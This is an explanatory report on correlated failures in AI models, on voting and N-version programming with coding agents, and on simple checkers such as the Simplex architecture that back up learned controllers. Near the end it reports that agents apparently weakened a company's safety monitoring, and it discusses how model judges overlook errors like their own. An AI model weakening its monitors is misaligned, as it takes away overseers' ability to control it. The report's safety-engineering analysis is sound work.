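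Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that any single number could capture shared failures, because the chance of a shared failure varies with the input. The NASA programs ran unchanged in six environments, but the benefit of voting differed from one environment to another. Likewise, if a factory adds a night shift, its robots will receive more dark images, and the share of failures that two vision models have in common may change even if neither model does. $\beta$ also simplifies by treating every shared failure as a failure of all versions. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, 551 of the 1,255 coincident failures involved exactly two of the 27 versions.

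A beta factor for models therefore has to come from running the actual versions on the kind of inputs they will receive in use. This is infeasible for extremely reliable systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability. Even for a fairly modest target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, Littlewood and colleagues estimate that engineers need about 46,000 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that the system meets it.

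Shared failures are easier to measure in models that make more mistakes. If two vision models each fail on 1% of images, each will fail on about 100 images in a labelled test set of 10,000, which is enough to estimate roughly how many failures they share. The estimate is only useful if the test images resemble what the robot will encounter, including the difficult cases.

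## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

AI models can provide redundancy in two ways. Several models can answer the same question, such as whether a job applicant has the required experience, or they can each write a program for the same task. In the second case, the programs do the work instead of the models, and engineers can read and test the code beforehand. Mistakes overlap in both cases, but the patterns differ, so results for answers are a poor guide to programs, and vice versa. Most of the experiments use large language models, the text-trained models behind chatbots.

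### Shared mistakes in answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared every pair of the 71 language models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, using their answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

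Random choice is a weak baseline for measuring agreement between models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of the agreement comes from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. A voter will still output a wrong answer if enough models choose it, whatever the reason they agree.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect: in the researchers' statistical model for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, and this rises to 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Using models from different companies also does not guarantee that the models are different. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave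 the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out how often two models are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from one that includes this, called error consistency, which other researchers devised to compare image classifiers with people. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{exp}$ the share that independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Error consistency is

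$$k = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90% of images. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{exp}$ is 0.82. If $c_{obs}$ is 0.91, then $k$ is 0.5, and both models are wrong on 5.5% of images instead of 1%. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to each option.

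They applied it to 130 language models, sorted into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. If a system has a backup model, upgrading both models may reduce failures overall, but the backup may miss a larger share of those that remain.

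This overlap also makes a model less reliable at checking another model's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against the small model's 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjustment for accuracy.

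In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models make the same mistakes from writing unrelated to those mistakes. If this works, a developer could find out which models differ without first collecting many failures. They collected 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to measure how much the responses differed. A compressor can store two texts that have many patterns in common in little more space than one. They then shuffled the bytes of each response, repeated the measurement, and kept only the part of the difference that the shuffled text could not account for.

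On each of ten sets of questions, pairs of models whose writing differed more by this measure shared fewer mistakes, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the average for shared mistakes fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. The scale allows for how strongly each wrong answer attracted the other 36 models, which largely addresses the objection about tempting options. The relationship is weak (the average rank correlation is −0.22), and even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group of models chosen this way is more reliable.

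In hiring, other employers act as an informal backup, because an applicant whom one company wrongly rejects can apply to the next. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and 20 language models. Each company interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 companies had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When randomly chosen language models ranked them, around 20% had none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not a count of errors. But it does show that a rejected applicant gets little protection from the next employer using a different model.

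### Does voting still help?

In a recent test on Colombian law, different AI models often seemed to make the same mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. The models' most popular answer was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

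Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, which scored about 75% on average, so the researchers go too far in concluding that it does not help. Voting is a reasonable choice only for a provider that does not know which model is best. The researchers also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore little evidence for their view that the group as a whole knows nearly all the answers.

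The models lacked the information needed to answer some of the hardest questions. Several questions referred to a document the models did not receive, and one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent to be in their training data. A sixteenth model of the same kind would not have helped with any of these.

The benefit of voting depends on how correlated the models' errors are. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, gave 28 models 1,557 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a program is correct or whether evidence supports a claim. Each model judged every task four times. Their analysis models each judgement as the result of a hidden score with one part common to all the models and another specific to each model. The correlation $\rho$ between two models' scores is 0 if their errors are independent and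 1 if their scores are identical.

When the same model judged an item again, the median correlation was 1.00, and a vote among three such repeats brought almost no benefit. For freely downloadable models from different families, the average was about 0.6. Suppose that each model is right with probability $p$, that $p$ is above one half, and that all pairs have the same correlation. As the number of voters grows without limit, the probability of a wrong majority does not fall to zero but approaches

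$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\rho = 0.6$, models that are each wrong 20% of the time can never get below about 14% by voting. Models that are each wrong 1% of the time can reach about 0.13%. Three independent versions with the same 1% error rate would reach 0.03%, so an unlimited number of these correlated models would do worse than three independent ones. The second example is only an illustration, since a correlation measured on Li and Hai's four tasks need not hold for models that accurate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) contains a proof of the same kind of limit.

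Engineers can also express the loss as a number of "effective" votes. If the errors themselves, and not hidden scores, have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ votes are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 votes. However many attempts follow, the total cannot exceed 3.3.

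A better way of counting votes can recover part of the loss. A large family of closely related models casts many votes but may provide little more information than one model. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which covers models that interpret images together with text, proposes that each family first vote internally and then cast a single vote. This improves on counting every model's vote equally only if families differ in size, errors are more alike within a family than between families, and each family is usually right.

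Another approach is to train a separate model to combine the answers. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), the answer options for the test questions included a plausible falsehood and a choice such as "I don't know". A majority vote chose the falsehood in 36.4% of cases, the best single model chose it in 33.7%, and the trained combination chose it in 26.1%. However, the combining model is also trained, so it may stop working well when the inputs change.

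A provider can also change how many votes an action requires. If three models watch for people near a robot, the robot can stop when any one of them detects somebody, because a needless stop usually does much less harm than an injury. Li and Hai tested such choices under different assumptions about how serious each kind of error is. Compared with majority voting, setting the threshold by the seriousness of each error cut the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale. Also accounting for correlations between the models' errors reduced it to 50.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from deciding which error matters more, which a provider can do before measuring any correlation. Correlation still weakens the protection, because all three models may miss the same person.

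Voting works better on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no questions. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, the correct answer to a mathematics problem can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered over many different values. This does little to help high-risk systems that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to stop a machine or grant a loan.

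### Do programs written by models fail together?

Ron and colleagues gave the Knight–Leveson specification to coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct software. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests, as the students' programs had to in 1986. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on one million random inputs.

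Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, but only about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the overlap because most of the expected 115 are chance overlaps with one very unreliable program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Among the other 47 programs, only about 30 coincident failures would be expected by chance, but at least 419 occurred.

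Many of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost on a line and fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit. The mistake occurred in all three programming languages and in programs written by several agent systems.

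The researchers then formed every possible group of three programs and had each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The average is misleading because 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the median number of failures was zero for both single programs and groups. The improvement was in the worst cases, as the worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419.

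More testing would have brought most of the same gain. The worst program accounted for 56% of single-program failures. Excluding it would have cut the average to about 173 failures, even without voting. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has roughly a 13% chance of passing 200 random tests, but almost no chance of passing 1,000.

Voting helped least against mistakes that programs shared. About a third of the groups failed on at least one input, and nearly all of these failed on around 419 inputs, probably because two or more of their members had made the circle mistake. None of the 11 admitted programs from one agent system, OpenAI's Codex, failed on any input. In hindsight, choosing Codex would have been better than voting, but the acceptance tests would not have shown this.

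One specification is a narrow basis for conclusions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. It discarded programs that failed basic tests, then counted a program, or a group of programs, as correct only if it passed every remaining test for its problem.

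Single programs were correct 88% of the time, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement expected if programs failed independently, but only 27% when all three came from the same model. The best combination of two models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, was correct 97% of the time, but GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. The researchers therefore advise developers to test the strongest single model before paying for several versions.

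Programs can share a flaw and still fail in different ways. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but when the researchers read the code, they found that most had the same underlying flaw. These programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Such programs might look diverse in testing and then fail together when the inputs change in operation.

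The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than expected by chance rose from 66% on ordinary inputs to 72% on edge cases. Part of this rise may be because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and more tests make an overlap easier to detect.

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes when answering questions, but in Pato Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, programs from stronger models failed less like those of other models. Pato Nogueira's team suggests that strong models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share. The studies used different models and measures, and the programming study left out the largest models, so the pattern may not hold for the best coding agents. Still, the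 contrast is a good reason not to estimate how programs will fail from how models answer questions.

### Cameras and other sensors

Two vision models that use the same camera share an input as well as any flaws from training. If dirt covers the lens or the lights go out, the image may not show a person who is there, and using different models cannot recover that information. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the difficulty of such an image is close to 1, so extra versions add almost no protection.

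Different kinds of sensor have different weaknesses. Cameras need external light. Lidar supplies its own, but fog scatters it. Radar works in the dark and in most fog, but gives a much coarser picture of an object's shape. Combining them is therefore a good way to get the low or even negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described, because one channel performs best in conditions where another performs worst.

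The rest of the design can undo this advantage. If developers label radar recordings by looking at the matching camera images, a person the camera did not capture goes unlabelled in the radar data too, and the radar model learns to ignore similar cases. A single learned model that merges all the sensor signals is another shared point of failure. One splash of mud can also cover both sensors if they are mounted side by side.

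Developers need to measure directly how much two vision systems' errors overlap, because they can't infer it from the correlations found in language models. They can sort labelled recordings by condition (darkness, fog, motion blur, a partly hidden person) and count how often both channels miss the person in each condition. Adding artificial blur or noise to clear images provides more cases, but changing only the camera image makes the other sensor look more independent than it is, because real fog affects both.

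A person watching the same video feed could also serve as the second channel. According to Goel and colleagues, earlier work by Geirhos and others found an early trend in which image models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. If that trend has continued, a human observer will catch fewer of a good model's mistakes than we might expect, given how differently people and models see.

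### When every model reads the same wrong record

Different models can also make the same mistake about a person when they rely on the same faulty data. For example, a bank might use three models from three suppliers to assess a loan application, and all three might read a credit record that wrongly includes another person's unpaid debt. All three may then recommend refusal even if their reasoning is sound, and their agreement makes the error harder to notice.

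In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) propose counting the separate sources of evidence behind a decision as well as the voters. They ask how many original faults it would take to mislead enough reviewers for an action to be approved. If two out of three reviewers must approve, one fault is enough when all three rely on the same source, but two are needed when each has a separate source. Adding more reviewers who read the same source cannot increase the number of faults needed unless the number of required approvals also rises.

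In one example, three reviewers consider a proposal to delete a copy of a database. Three queries are still running on the copy, but a monitoring service reports none. If all three reviewers see only that report, they have good reason to approve the deletion. If two of them instead check network traffic and the database's own status, they can see that the copy is in use and outvote the third.

He and Yu simulated such cases with two-out-of-three voting. When the reviewers shared faulty evidence, the group approved an unsafe action 97.3% of the time if they all used the same model and 96.8% if they used different models. When they used the same model but separate evidence, the rate was 6.7%. These figures follow from failure probabilities that the researchers set. The simulation included no real models, which might notice that a record looks odd or misread a correct one. It illustrates how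 shared evidence can make reviewers fail together but does not measure how large the effect is in practice.

Sources that look separate may also have a common origin. Two credit agencies can hold the same false entry because the same lender reported it to both. A bank that wants an independent check needs evidence that reached it by another route, such as the applicant's bank statements or a letter from the lender confirming who owed the debt. The provider of a credit model can design it to accept such evidence, but the bank usually decides which records to enter.

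### Which kinds of diversity have evidence behind them?

The table ranks the sources of diversity by how well experiments support them. The last three rank lowest because only arguments and simulations support them, which does not mean that they work less well. For programs, the percentages are the improvement that groups of three achieved, as a share of the ideal improvement they would have achieved if their failures were independent.

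| What differs | Evidence from answers | Evidence from programs |
|---|---|---|
| Model or supplier | Correlation of about 0.6 between families, against nearly 1 for repeats of one model (Li and Hai) | 44% with different models, 27% with one (Pato Nogueira and colleagues) |
| Architecture | Models with the same base architecture agree on errors 8 percentage points more often (Kim and colleagues) | No separate measurement |
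| Programming language | Does not apply | 44% with different languages, 37% with one (Pato Nogueira and colleagues) |
| Prompt | No useful gain in competition mathematics (*Model Capability Dominates*) | 44% with different prompts, 41% with one (Pato Nogueira and colleagues) |
| Random seed (another run of the same model) | Almost no gain from voting (Li and Hai) | 27% (Pato Nogueira and colleagues) |
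| Sensor or source of evidence | Physical reasons for sensors; a simulation for records (He and Yu) | Does not apply |
| Method that does not learn from data | Argument only | Does not apply |
| Training data | No experiment that isolates it | No experiment that isolates it |

Changing the model or supplier has the best experimental support as a way to reduce shared mistakes, but most of the benefit may come from changing the model and little from changing the supplier. After adjusting for capability, Li and Hai could not establish that models from the same family shared more errors than others when the correct decision was to reject. In the study by Ron and colleagues, 55% of comparable pairs of programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. A provider that buys a second model from another company therefore still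 has to test the two together.

Using a different architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. Goel and colleagues reached this conclusion after studying Mamba, which processes text quite differently from most language models. The experiments with random seeds only reran a finished model. Training a new model from a different random starting point is a bigger change and may have a larger effect.

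The effect of training data may be the most important gap in the evidence. The ISO/IEC report recommends varying the data, with good reason, because cases that are rare in one dataset may be common in another. But suppliers that train on different data usually differ in many other ways, so comparisons between them cannot isolate the effect of the data.

For a factory robot, a second kind of sensor is probably a better first investment than a second model for the same camera, even though using a second model has been tested in more experiments. A radar unit can detect a person who does not appear in the camera image, which a second model cannot do from the same image. For a bank, the cheapest way to add a different kind of check may be a fixed rule that compares the monthly repayment with the applicant's income. The rule is not derived from past lending data, so there is no reason to expect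 it to share the model's blind spots, but both will be wrong if the income on file is wrong.

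## Can a simple checker back up a complex model?

A fixed rule about repayments and income cannot assess a loan application, but it can catch some mistakes made by a model that does. Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one, so engineers may be able to verify a checker, such as the speed limiter on the robot arm, even if they cannot verify the model.

Lui Sha made the case for this approach in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. The fast program sorts the list first. A small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any items, then checks the order in a single pass. If the order is wrong or the program takes too long, the slow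 program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, however many faults the fast program has.

### The Simplex architecture

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because engineers often cannot tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks whether a simple, verified controller could still recover if the machine carried out the command.

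The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command, and a monitor predicts the resulting state. If the verified controller could bring the machine back to safety from that state, the command goes through, even if it is a poor choice. Otherwise, a switch blocks the command and gives control to the verified controller. The monitor can return control to the complex controller once the machine is well clear of danger.

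Engineers have to work out in advance which states the verified controller can recover from. If they include states it can't recover from, the monitor may wait until recovery is impossible. If they leave out too many states it can recover from, the verified controller will often take over when nothing is wrong.

Boeing decided against separately developed versions of the same software for its 777, but according to Sha, the aircraft does have a simpler second controller. It uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The more sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions those laws can handle.

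"Doer/checker" is a more general name for pairing a component that does the work with one that can block its output. Aviation engineers use the term "runtime assurance" for an arrangement with much the same roles. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM International, describes runtime assurance mainly for drones.

| Role | Simplex | Doer/checker | ASTM standard |
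|---|---|---|---|
| Does the normal work | High-performance controller | Doer | Complex function |
| Watches for danger | Decision module | Checker | Safety monitor |
| Takes over | High-assurance controller | Fallback, if there is one | Recovery function |

Under the ASTM standard, the designer must determine where the monitor can detect danger and where a recovery function can deal with it. The system may operate only where both are possible. For example, a drone whose only recovery function is to land has no protection over a lake, no matter how good its monitor is.

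The complex function can also be a person. The standard's main example is a system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters that takes control from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control. The monitor works without information about why the pilot failed to pull up, and it would work the same way if a neural network were flying.

### The last moment to hand over

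The ASTM standard uses two limits. The system must never cross the outer one, and the monitor acts when the system reaches the inner one, called the trigger threshold. The gap between them has to allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Suppose a drone is flying straight towards the edge of its permitted area at 15 metres per second. Its verified controller can brake at 5 m/s², but it takes half a second for the monitor to detect the danger and the brakes to take effect. The drone covers 7.5 metres in that time and another 22.5 metres while braking, so it seems to need 30 metres to stop.

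This is too optimistic, because the complex controller is still flying the drone during the half second and may be speeding up. Let $v$ be the speed, $t$ the delay, $a$ the greatest possible acceleration, $b$ the braking rate and $e$ the largest error in the measured position. The distance the drone needs is

$$d = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v+at)^2}{2b} + e.$$

With $a = 4$ m/s² and $e = 3$ metres, this comes to about 40 metres. The monitor must therefore hand over control at least 40 metres from the edge, a distance flown in less than three seconds.

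A fixed threshold of 40 metres would leave the complex controller only 36% of a square field 200 metres wide. The standard also permits thresholds that change during operation. At 3 metres per second, the same drone needs only 7.5 metres, so it could slowly inspect a fence that it must not approach at full speed.

The result is only as accurate as the figures in the formula. If a tailwind reduced the braking rate to 3 m/s², the drone would need 59 metres to stop, and a monitor that triggered braking 40 metres from the edge could let it cross.

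### Experiments with learned controllers

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Simplex on a pole that a motor keeps upright by moving an arm beneath it. A small neural network controlled the motor, with a conventional controller as the backup. Every two milliseconds, the monitor calculated an index that is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can certainly recover. When a researcher pushed the pole hard, the network made matters worse, and the backup took over and steadied it. The network regained control only after the index fell below 0.1, which kept control from switching back and forth between the two.

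This monitor checked the current state without predicting the next one, so a single bad command could in principle have taken the pole past recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues accepted this risk because time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They never saw such a failure happen.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) found that prediction was crucial. They built a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. To imitate a dangerous fault, they reversed the main controller's steering commands. The monitor made a decision at each 0.05-second step, and the researchers varied how many steps ahead it looked.

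In a simulation with idealised physics, looking one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit, and it never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. The real robot strayed up to 11.4 metres with the same setting. Looking ten steps ahead kept it within the limit in seven of nine combinations of backup and path. Looking fifteen steps ahead did so in all nine, and the robot strayed at most 0.68 metres. The mathematical guarantee applied to a simplified robot, and the real one moved slightly differently. Even a verified backup therefore needs physical tests to set its safety margin.

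The two combinations that failed at ten steps both used a pair of backup controllers, one that could recover from larger deviations and one that was faster. In the idealised simulation, the pair let the main controller stray slightly further before a takeover. But on the real robot, each backup on its own stayed within the limit at ten steps.

A neural network trained to imitate a human driver then steered the robot around an urban test track, while the monitor checked twelve steps ahead. In three runs, the backup took control about once per run, for at most about a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. This is a good result, but three runs are far too few to estimate how often the combined system would fail.

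### A channel that may be perfect

Experiments like these cannot establish very low failure rates, and multiplying the failure rates of two complex versions is wrong when they tend to fail on the same inputs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) presents a method that avoids this problem when a complex channel is paired with a very simple one.

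One example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions that require a shutdown). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no dangerous faults.

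Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it would never have a critical failure, however long it operated. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. As a worst case, they assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Then

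$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

If $p_A = 0.001$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the system fails on at most one in 100,000 demands. The 0.01 means that if engineers built 100 simple channels by the same process, they would expect about one to contain a critical fault, not that the simple channel fails on 1% of demands.

Multiplying the two probabilities does not assume that the channels fail independently. The difficulty of an input affects whether the complex channel fails, but not whether the simple channel contains a critical fault. If both probabilities are known, the complex channel's failure on one demand therefore gives no information about whether the simple channel is perfect. The worst-case assumption already covers an imperfect simple channel that fails on the same hard inputs.

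The bound also assumes that each channel can make the system safe by itself, that the channels share very little equipment, and that the engineers have defined the critical failures correctly. In practice nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and a misunderstanding of what the system must do could affect both channels.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability $C$ for shared causes, which gives a total of about $C + p_A p_B$. They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for $C$, which doubles the failure probability in the example to 0.00002. Reducing both $p_A$ and $p_B$ to 0.0001 would lower their product to 0.00000001, but the total would still be about 0.00001.

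In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) offer another way to handle uncertainty about the two figures, which amounts to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million.

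The argument does not depend on the complex channel being conventional software, so the channel could be a neural network with a measured failure rate. That rate may change with the conditions. If a vision model fails on 0.1% of demands in testing but 5% in fog, the bound rises from 0.00001 in testing to 0.0005 in fog. The simple channel still makes the bound 100 times lower than the model's own failure rate, provided that fog does not affect the simple channel's sensors.

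### False alarms

If either channel can stop a machine, a false alarm in either one will stop it needlessly. False alarms can happen at any moment, while a danger can be missed only when one is present. A monitor that makes 20 checks a second and wrongly raises the alarm once in 100,000 checks will produce a false alarm about every 83 minutes. If real dangers occur once in 1,000 hours, there will be 720 false alarms for each real danger.

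Jäger and colleagues recorded such a case. When their robot's planner recalculated the route, the path briefly appeared to bend sharply, and the backup took over for a single step. They had already reduced false alarms by estimating each bend from a longer stretch of path, but this can make a real sharp bend look gentler than it is. Looking further ahead also makes the backup take over earlier, so the robot loses some of the benefit of its better controller.

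Efforts to avoid false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London landed safely in Amsterdam after two engines stopped. The tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. As Littlewood and Rushby recount, the computer in charge of moving the fuel could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms, since the control computers had better data.

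The ASTM standard recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate. To do this, they must decide openly how many needless interventions they will accept in exchange for the protection.

### What a simple checker cannot do

As with the speed limiter, somebody has to be able to write down the condition that the checker enforces. This is possible for a distance or a dose. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery by pressing a button. No engineer can verify the patient's behavior, but a simple limit on the dose can prevent an overdose.

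No comparable formula defines a fair hiring decision. A checker could confirm that the model did not reject an applicant for lacking a licence that is in the file. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) also suggests probing for bias by running a system several times with slightly different inputs. An employer could submit the same CV under two names and compare the scores. Different scores would reveal a problem, but equal scores would not show that the decision was fair, because the model might undervalue both applicants' experience for the same bad reason.

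A checker can also fail because of its inputs. If a drone's monitor and its main controller use the same faulty satellite receiver, both may calculate that the drone is still inside its boundary after it has left. Littlewood and Rushby point to the 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor method of filtering false spikes out of sensor data, in software that had no diverse backup.

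In a second experiment, Nesti and colleagues gave a rover's neural network both camera images and lidar distances, while the safety monitor used only lidar. A blinded camera would not affect the monitor, but a faulty lidar could cause errors in both the monitor and the network.

Some checkers have to be learned models themselves, because a conventional program can compare a distance with a limit but usually cannot recognise a pedestrian in an image. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but they want such checkers to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. Nobody can plausibly claim that a learned checker is perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby's bound no longer applies, and developers would again have to measure how often the two models fail together.

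The complex component must also be unable to alter the checker. Sha lists this protection first among the properties engineers need to verify. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the monitor in two isolated parts of the same computer. In the pendulum experiment, the network received sensor readings from the protected part and sent back proposed commands, but it had no direct access to the sensors or the motor. The monitor also checked that the commands arrived on time.

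This separation is just as important for software agents that can access other programs. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed two recent cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. A provider can reduce this risk by running the monitor under a separate account whose settings the agent has no permission to change.

### Guard the model or improve it?

In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to guard AI components, an approach they call the "dependability" perspective. The alternative, which they call the "trustworthy" perspective, is to try to provide assurance for the components themselves. In their 2025 paper, they call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and urge policymakers to encourage or require external monitoring, diversity and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk applications.

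People who prefer to improve the model can argue that external checks are weakest where a system relies most on AI. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify and check for general-purpose systems based on language models. A guard also does not make a bad model useful. If the model keeps approaching the limit, the backup will be in control most of the time, and under the ASTM standard, designers should not use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design. Littlewood and Rushby's formula gives some support to both sides, because halving the model's failure rate lowers the product of the two as much as halving the chance that the checker is imperfect.

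*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) combines the two approaches. Testing shows how the model fails and helps set the monitor's thresholds, verification supplies the safety conditions, and a Simplex layer restricts what the model may do during operation.

For a drone or a factory robot, the simple checker deserves priority because engineers can verify it now and it keeps working after the model is retrained. Hiring and credit providers should add simple checks for the few conditions they can write down, but most of the protection for applicants has to come from other measures, including the quality of the model.

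## How can a system tell that it should stop relying on its model?

No simple rule can detect when a vision model has mistaken a worker for a crate, so statistics about the model's inputs or outputs have to trigger the backup. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data. Selective prediction identifies answers that are probably wrong, so the model can withhold them.

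A model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones, although it usually does better on inputs like those it was trained on. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of both from an image classifier. The classifier labelled 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When the researchers brightened the photographs to a level that the training data did not contain, it still labelled 80.4% correctly, so a detector that rejected every brightened image would have discarded about four correct answers for each wrong one. The classifier also got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, although these were the inputs most familiar to it.

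The same can happen with loans. An applicant may earn a living in a way that never appears in a bank's records, yet have so much debt that the bank should obviously refuse the loan. Another may have an ordinary file but be about to lose their job.

### When declining costs less than a mistake

Chow's rule, named after the computer scientist C. K. Chow, gives the condition for declining. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is correct, $c_e$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c_d$ the cost of declining. The model should decline when

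$$(1-p)\,c_e > c_d.$$

If a wrong lending decision costs €2,000 on average and a manual review costs €100, the model should refer a case to a reviewer whenever its chance of error is above 5%. The cost of a review should include the reviewer's mistakes and the applicant's wait. A bank that counts only staff time will set the threshold too low and send too many cases to review.

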